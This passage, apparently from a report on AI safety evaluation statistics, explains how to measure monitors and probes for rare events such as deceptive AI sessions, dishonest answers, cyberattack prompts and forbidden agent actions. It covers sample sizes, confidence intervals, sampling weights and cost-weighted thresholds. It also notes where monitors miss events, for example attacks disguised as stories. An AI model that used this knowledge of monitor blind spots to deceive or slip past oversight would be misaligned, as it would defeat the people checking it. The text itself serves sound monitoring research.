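If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This equals 5% when np is about 3, so an evaluator who sees no events can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. Zero events in 3,000 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.1%. The table above has 0.12% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% at each end.

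*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the idea to Clopper and Pearson's work in 1934 and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety benchmarks. If a model produced no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful outputs was below 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing no harmful outputs in 520 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or 300,000 if the rate is one in 100,000, and about 30 million for the hypothetical catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

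Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favors a lower harm rate over a higher one. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a benchmark that is informative about common harms can be nearly useless for rare ones.

Evaluators can also use a more discriminating test instead of adding prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harm, would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. That is as much evidence for the safe model as about 4,400 clean prompts provide when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. These success rates are hypothetical, and Kaur notes that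 laboratories rarely report how often a procedure succeeds on a model known to have the dangerous capability. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the last.

Ordinary benchmark prompts are often not independent either, since many share a template. If each cluster has m prompts and the correlation within clusters is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With clusters of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give a limit of about 2% instead of 0.57%. This correction is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. If the test finds no harm, the data contain no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to assume a value.

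Evaluators also need to count the right unit, whether prompts or responses. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. Kaur shows that this result puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. That range doesn't measure the share of responses that are bad, which is closer to what users experience.

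A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur found that prompts from two benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. However, those queries were ordinary ones, and the benchmarks may more closely resemble real attacks.

### Intervals for F1 and AUPRC

F1 combines precision and recall, so the intervals for a single proportion don't apply to it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that adds one to each cell of the two-by-two table, draws a few thousand sets of cell probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution defined by the new counts, and computes F1 for each set. The middle 95% of these values is the interval. Anglin also adds one artificial case to each cell, but then uses an ordinary bootstrap. In simulations where 10% of cases were events, this nearly always reached 95% coverage, while the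 bootstrap without the artificial cases rarely reached 90% on samples of 30 to 100. With only two or three events, however, the artificial cases can influence F1 as much as the real ones.

For AUPRC, the bootstrap has another problem. If a large test set has ten events, a random resample of it will usually have between 4 and 17, and AUPRC depends on the base rate. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, therefore recommend a stratified bootstrap:

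1. Draw as many events as the test set has, with replacement, from the events alone.
2. Do the same for the non-events.
3. Compute AUPRC on the combined resample.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the values.

An evaluator who wants AUPRC at the deployment base rate can compute calibrated average precision in the third step. This keeps every event, whatever the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues used this measure for attack rates from 1% to 10% and calculated its intervals by bootstrapping the full test set.

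The stratified bootstrap still only resamples events already in the test set, so it can't account for events unlike them. If all ten events score higher than every non-event, AUPRC is 1 in every resample and the confidence interval has zero width.

Boyd and colleagues favour a 95% confidence interval that treats AUPRC as a proportion and the number of events, n, as its sample size. The formula takes the log-odds of the estimate, ln(A/(1 − A)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n·A(1 − A)), and converts the limits back. For an AUPRC of 0.50, this gives 0.22 to 0.78 with 10 events, 0.40 to 0.60 with 100, and 0.47 to 0.53 with 1,000. The formula does not account for the number of non-events, so the interval may be too narrow when a few high-scoring non-events largely determine the result. In their simulations, most ways of calculating AUPRC also tended to give values that were too high when there were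 only ten events.

No single minimum works for every metric. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 tasks with 19 models each and found that reliable intervals required between a few dozen and several thousand cases.

### Finding more events without biasing the result

Reviewers can find more events for the same effort if they label suspicious cases more often than ordinary ones. To avoid bias, the evaluator must give every case some chance of selection and weight each selected case by the inverse of that chance.

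In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the cases into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of the example monitor's 10,089 flagged sessions and 1,000 of its 989,911 unflagged ones. Each flagged session in the sample then represents about 10 sessions, and each unflagged one about 990. The table shows the results if every count equals its expected value.

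| Measure | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| FPR | 49.8% | 1.0% |
| Recall | 99.9% | 90% |
| Precision | 0.89% | 0.89% |

Leaving out the weights makes the estimated base rate 45 times too high and the estimated FPR 50 times too high. It also makes the monitor appear to catch almost everything, because the sample contains few of the sessions where misses could occur. Precision is unaffected because it depends only on the flagged group, which the reviewers sampled evenly.

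Weights remove the bias, but the recall estimate still depends on whether reviewers happen to see a missed event. The 1,000 unflagged sessions contain 0.01 missed events on average, so about 99% of the time reviewers will find none and estimate recall at 100%. Otherwise they will usually find one, conclude that the monitor missed about 990 events, and estimate recall at about 8%. By the rule of three, finding none is consistent with up to nearly 3,000 missed events, which would put recall at 3%. To rule out more than 30 missed events, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 unflagged sessions without finding one.

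A better plan is to concentrate on the unflagged sessions where misses are most likely, such as those that score just below the threshold or that a different kind of detector flags. Importance sampling extends this by giving each case its own chance of selection. A case's weight is p/q, where p is its chance of selection under uniform sampling and q is its actual chance.

*Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026) used importance sampling to score explanations of neurons in image models. The score is the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether people see the described concept in each image. Asking people about all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per explanation, but a small uniform sample might contain no images of a rare concept.

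The study's first technique, model-guided importance sampling, uses SigLIP, a model that takes little compute to run, to predict which images show the concept. It then samples more often the images that would contribute most to the correlation if those predictions were correct. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly across all images, so every image has some chance of selection and no weight can exceed five. The technique reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

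The second technique, Bayesian rating aggregation, accounts for the raters' mistakes, which occurred about 23% of the time. It uses Bayes' rule to combine their answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 5% and three raters say yes, the updated probability is only 66%. If two say yes and one says no, it is 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. The prior can also come from SigLIP's prediction for each image. This technique reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three.

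Together, the two techniques cut costs about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations. The savings depend on the setting. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported a 150-fold saving, with an estimated rater error of 13%. Savings for harmful outputs would depend on how well a cheap model can predict which outputs are harmful. The techniques don't make the harmful outputs it misses any easier to find.

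### Adding a model's labels to human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with a model's labels on every case. In its basic form, the estimated rate of harm is the share of all cases that the model flags, plus the average difference (human label minus model label) on the cases humans labeled. The second part corrects the model's bias. PPI++, the version described earlier, can give the model's labels less weight.

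With rare events, basic prediction-powered inference can be less precise than using human labels alone. Suppose people label 10,000 random sessions from the example monitor's million. The base rate estimated from their labels alone has a standard error of about 0.01%, as large as the rate itself. Prediction-powered inference raises the standard error to about 0.1%, because the monitor's false alarms make the human and model labels differ in 1% of sessions. PPI++ avoids this increase by giving the monitor's labels almost no weight, but it reduces the variance by at most 0.8% compared with using human labels alone.

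Using the monitor to choose which sessions people read helps more. Prediction-powered inference still works with this sample if the evaluator weights each difference by the inverse of that session's chance of selection. For example, if people read every flagged session, they correct every false alarm, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the misses.

### Probes trained on one to ten positives

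A developer may have only a few confirmed examples of a misbehaviour to train a detector on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether many ordinary (negative) examples can partly make up for this shortage. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and, on the MASK benchmark, dishonest answers. One set of probes used as many negatives as positives, and the other used 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

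The table shows the average gain from using many negatives for the five kinds of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall is at an FPR of 1%.

| Test | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | 0.012 | −0.031 |
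| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives clearly helped when positives were scarcest, but the benefit did not generalize well to text messages, which the probes had not trained on. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing them tenfold or twentyfold with generated spam made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style.

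Half the cases in every test set were positives. That balance is fine for comparing ways of training a probe by AUROC or by recall at a fixed FPR, but it is little help in estimating what fraction of flags would be correct in deployment. At a base rate of 0.01%, even a probe that caught every event at an FPR of 1% would have a precision of only 1%. An operator would need a much lower FPR, and measuring such a low rate takes far more negatives than a balanced test set of this size contains.

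The study also had many more positives for testing than for training. A handful of positives may be enough to train a useful probe, but a developer needs more to measure how well it works. A developer with only ten confirmed cases could train on five and test on the other five, but catching all five would show only that recall is probably above 48%. That developer also could not reliably identify the five best kinds of probe, so the averages in the table may be optimistic.

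## How should the costs of misses and false alarms enter the metric?

To decide whether a monitor is worth running, an operator needs to know how much harm a missed event does compared with a false alarm, even if the monitor's recall and false positive rate (FPR) are known exactly. Any metric that combines the two errors into one number weights one against the other, even if the evaluator never chose the weights.

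Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, while the Peirce score counts one of the example monitor's misses as heavily as 9,999 false alarms. Few operators would choose either weighting, but Flores, Schiff and colleagues found that over half of the papers on yes/no classifiers at two major 2024 conferences reported accuracy (*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, 2025).

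The weights are harder to see in other metrics. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that 1 − F1 is the number of errors divided by the number of events plus the number of flags. If two detectors make the same number of errors, the one that flags more therefore has the higher F1. With 100 events, a detector with 50 misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.67, while one with no misses and 50 false alarms has an F1 of 0.80. For calibrated scores, AUROC averages the cost of errors over many thresholds, and the detector's own scores determine how much each threshold counts.

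### The probability at which a flag pays

Suppose a case has probability p of being an event, a miss costs C_FN, a false alarm costs C_FP, and correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the case unflagged costs p·C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every case with a probability above 0.1%.

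Weather forecasters use a version called the cost–loss model, which Flores and colleagues trace to Ångström in 1922. Protection costs C whether or not the storm comes, and a storm without protection causes a loss of L, so protection is worthwhile when the probability of a storm, p, exceeds C/L. This is the same rule with C_FP = C and C_FN = L − C. It suits human review well because reviewers also spend time on correct flags.

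Reviewing the example monitor's 10,089 flags finds 90 deceptive sessions, or one per 112 reviews, compared with one per 10,000 when reviewing sessions at random. If a review costs $2, reviewing the flags is worthwhile when catching a deceptive session is worth more than $224, so a monitor can be worth using even if its precision is below 1%. If each flag instead blocks the user automatically, the monitor blocks 111 harmless sessions for every deceptive one, which is justified only if one deception does more harm than 111 wrongful blocks.

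The figure of 112 reviews per event is an average, and the lowest-scoring flagged sessions are much less likely to be events. If the monitor's scores for events and non-events were normally distributed with equal spread, the lowest-scoring flagged session would have only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being an event. For an operator who values catching an event at 500 reviews, the best threshold would flag about 4,300 sessions and catch 83 events. It would miss seven more events than the current threshold, a loss equivalent to 3,500 reviews, but save about 5,800 reviews.

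### Expected cost and net benefit

The expected cost per case adds up both kinds of error:

expected cost = C_FN·π·(1 − recall) + C_FP·(1 − π)·FPR

An evaluator can set π to the base rate expected in deployment, even if the share of events in the test set is different. Ferrer recommends dividing the resulting cost by the cost of never flagging or always flagging, whichever is lower. A value above 1 means the operator would do better to ignore the detector.

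The table compares the example monitor with the stricter monitor (recall 0.50, FPR 0.0001) from the section on precision-recall curves. Lower values are better.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Example monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 5.0 |

In the last row, misses are so costly that reviewing every session is cheaper than relying on either monitor.

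Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which expresses the result in events caught:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n · t/(1 − t)

Here t is the probability threshold implied by the costs of misses and false alarms. At t = 0.1%, the example monitor has a net benefit of 80 per million sessions, so it is as useful as one that catches 80 of the 100 events with no false alarms. At t = 1%, its net benefit is −11 per million, which is worse than no monitor. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the curves for flagging every session and flagging none.

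Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means doctors accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Of 894 patients, 434 had malignant tumours, and the model flagged 414 of these and 164 benign ones. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (1/9)·164/894 = 0.443. Operating extensively on everyone would give 0.428, so the model, whose AUROC is 0.91, adds only about 14 net true positives per 1,000 patients at this threshold.

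Net benefit and expected cost contain the same information at a given threshold, but researchers use them differently. They often search for the threshold that minimises expected cost. In the tumour study that threshold was 6%, not the 10% implied by the relative harms of misses and false alarms, probably because the model underestimated the risk (23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted). Net benefit at 10% includes the harm from this miscalibration, whereas tuning the threshold to minimise expected cost can hide it.

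### The weights behind Google's misuse probes

Google DeepMind has published the weights it gave to misses and false alarms when comparing misuse detectors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash activations to recognise prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

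The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The hard negatives were harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and they considered occasional false alarms on these acceptable.

They used the same weights to rank 16 classifiers on nine test sets. The published scores match a calculation that first averages the rates within each of the three groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had an average false-alarm rate of 0.5% on ordinary traffic, a miss rate of 11.5%, and a false-alarm rate of 16.9% on hard negatives. Its score is therefore (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9)/57 = 2.04%, the best of the 16.

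It would be easy to conclude that Google considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, not to individual errors, and there is far more ordinary traffic than there are attacks. Leaving out the hard negatives, the implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm is

C_FN / C_FP = (5/50) · (1 − π)/π

With these weights, a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, but only about 10 if one in 100 is. Using the same weights on traffic with a different base rate therefore changes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm.

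In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the lower weight led to extremely high miss rates, and they published both sets of results. The table shows how the change affected the probe they selected for further experiments.

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 1.0% | 0.3% |
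| False alarms, hard negatives | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Misses, average of five attack sets | 16.5% | 28.7% |
| Misses, attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |
| Rank of the probe | 6th of 16 | 2nd of 15 |
| Rank of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1st of 16 | 8th of 15 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same decisions in both columns and fell seven places only because the weights and the probes' thresholds changed. With misses weighted 1, a probe that missed 92% of attacks hidden in very long prompts ranked third. The paper reports both versions and every separate error rate, which matters because changing weights after seeing the results can favour a preferred method.

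The same change would reverse the choice between the two monitors above. With weights of 50 and 5, the example monitor has the lower weighted error (1.0 against 2.5). With weights of 50 and 1, the stricter monitor has the lower error (0.51 against 0.60). All four figures are before dividing by the sum of the weights.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the computing cost. With an inexpensive second check like this, many false alarms at the first stage are acceptable.

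### When reviewers' time is fixed

Many operators have a fixed number of reviewers and no agreed weight for a miss. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity sets the threshold in practice, rather than a target for precision. It cites earlier work in which reviewers could audit only 2% of an agent's runs.

The natural metric is then recall among the K cases that people can read, as suggested earlier. Flores and colleagues show that when K is fixed, precision, recall and net benefit all rank detectors in the same order, because each depends only on the number of events found.

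The next table assumes that the example monitor gives scores with equal-spread normal distributions, so reviewers can start with the most suspicious sessions.

| Reviews | Events found | Reviews per additional event | Value of an event that justifies the last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 7 reviews |
| 1,000 | 69 | 31 | 90 reviews |
| 10,089 | 90 | about 430 | about 1,500 reviews |

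The last column shows that a budget also implies a cost ratio. An operator who stops at 1,000 reviews is treating an event as worth about 90 reviews. If a missed deception would do far more damage than that, the operator should hire more reviewers.

Ranking matters a great deal when review time is limited. If the monitor returned only yes or no, reviewers with time for 1,000 sessions would have to pick flagged sessions at random and would find about nine events instead of 69. A coarse score causes a similar problem. If a monitor gives its highest score to 0.5% of harmless sessions, no threshold can bring the FPR below 0.5% unless the monitor flags nothing at all.

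Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate in advance, because the implied probability threshold varies with the base rate. This objection is sound when more reviews can be bought at a known price, but weaker when staff numbers are fixed for the month. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on probes that monitor AI agents, allows either a false-alarm budget or declared costs, and uses a budget because its experiments did not measure costs. It also warns that a detector can stay within its overall false-alarm budget while exceeding it on one type of task.

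An evaluation can report results at several review budgets instead of relying on one. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) compares methods for finding the false alarms among a monitor's flags when people can recheck 5%, 10% or 20% of those flags. Its method found 4.67, 9 and 15 more false alarms than a language model judge at those budgets.

### Some events are much worse than others

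So far every miss has been equally harmful. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 events do one unit of harm each, nine do 100 units each and one does 10,000. A monitor that catches all but the worst event has a recall of 0.99 but catches only 9% of the harm, while one that catches only the worst event has a recall of 0.01 but catches 91%.

Weighting each event by its severity fixes this, but the result then depends on very few cases. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these 100 events it is 1.2, so the severity-weighted recall is about as uncertain as a recall measured on a single event. The weighted recall will be close to 0.9 or 0.1, depending mostly on whether the monitor caught that one session.

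It is usually better to report recall separately for each level of severity, with the number of events in each, and to look for more examples of the most severe events. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) gives similar advice for medical images. It recommends expected cost if the cost of each type of error can be estimated, and otherwise separate results for each class.

Severity should also affect which cases people read first. A session with a 50% chance of one unit of harm has an expected harm of 0.5, while one with a 1% chance of 10,000 units has an expected harm of 100. Ranking by probability alone puts the first session on top. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on the resources a review takes and whether the reviewer can act on the problem. In its tests with a 20% review budget, this ranking nearly tied with one based on risk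 alone on one measure and beat it on another. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can act on.

### What published guidance recommends

| Source | Recommends | Advises against |
|---|---|---|
| Maier-Hein and colleagues | Several complementary metrics, including AUROC, and expected cost if errors differ in severity | Relying on one metric |
| Van Calster and colleagues | AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted probabilities for events and non-events | F1, AUPRC, partial AUROC |
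| Ferrer | Normalised expected cost for decisions, proper scoring rules for probabilities | F1 and its variants, phi, expected calibration error |
| Flores and colleagues | Precision or recall at K for fixed budgets, net benefit for known costs, Brier or logarithmic scores for uncertain ones | Accuracy, unless errors cost the same |

All four want costs to be explicit when a metric informs a decision, but they are not fully independent, since Van Calster and Ferrer also helped to write *Metrics Reloaded*. Maier-Hein and colleagues accept F1 and its variants for measuring performance on a single class, while Ferrer argues that expected cost can always replace them. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) repeats this advice.

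Van Calster and colleagues also make a point that applies directly to safety monitors. The costs of misses and false alarms depend on the decision, not on the base rate, so an event's rarity doesn't by itself justify weighting misses more heavily. For this reason, they criticise choosing the threshold that maximises the Peirce score, because that amounts to flagging every case whose probability exceeds the base rate, which is 0.01% for the example monitor.

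The medical recommendations need some adaptation for safety monitors. A yes/no monitor has no calibration plot and only one meaningful point on its ROC curve, but its expected cost is easy to compute. In the tumour study, almost half the patients had cancer, and doctors considered thresholds from 5% to 40%. A safety monitor may need a threshold of 0.1% or lower, where calibration is much harder to check.

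### When nobody knows the costs

The main objection to cost-based metrics is that nobody knows what a deceptive session or a wrongful block costs. Switching to F1 or accuracy doesn't avoid this problem, because those metrics also assign weights to misses and false alarms. It is better to report results over a range of costs and check whether the decision changes.

We can rule out some detectors without knowing the costs of misses and false alarms. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* proves that, for any costs and base rate, some point on the ROC convex hull has the lowest expected cost. The hull is the line a string would form if stretched over the top of all the detectors' ROC points. A detector below the hull is therefore never the only best choice. The two monitors compared above are both on the hull, and each is best over part of the range.

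| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Flag nothing |
| 2 to 247 | Stricter monitor |
| 248 to 98,990 | Example monitor |
| Above 98,990 | Flag everything |

To choose between these monitors, an operator only needs to judge whether a miss is worse than about 250 false alarms.

For monitors that give probabilities, Flores and colleagues average the cost over a plausible range of thresholds. The ordinary Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so only 1% of its weight falls on thresholds below 1%, where most decisions about rare harms lie. The logarithmic score gives more weight to very low and very high thresholds. Their bounded version of the Brier score counts only thresholds between two limits, a and b. To calculate it, they raise predictions below a to a and lower those above b to b, compute the Brier score, subtract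 the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment, and divide by b − a.

The bounded score was tested on breast cancer prediction, where experts disagree about whether preventive treatment should start at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the untuned version (0.0415 against 0.0263), but a better bounded score between 1.66% and 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662).

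Averaging over a range of costs works only if people can agree on a plausible range. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes the same limit for decision curves. Estimates of the cost of a catastrophic failure may differ by a factor of a million, and the average over such a range depends mostly on how the evaluator weights the costs within it. In that case, the evaluator should publish the whole curve and the cost ratio at which the preferred detector changes.

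The cost of a false alarm may also rise with the number of false alarms. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies monitors that check the actions of AI agents used to test computer security, before the agents carry them out. A miss lets a forbidden action go ahead, while a false alarm sends a legitimate one to a person for approval. Too many of these requests can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve them without really checking. The paper compares set-ups that differ in the judge model and in how the judge receives the agent's transcript. Because the two errors have such different consequences, it recommends two set-ups instead of choosing by F1 alone: one that keeps recall high at low cost, and another that pushes recall as high as possible before precision collapses. The formulas above leave out approval fatigue, which can have a large effect. If reading 10,089 flags made reviewers overlook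 a third of the real events among them, the example monitor's effective recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.60, and finding each event would take 168 reviews instead of 112.
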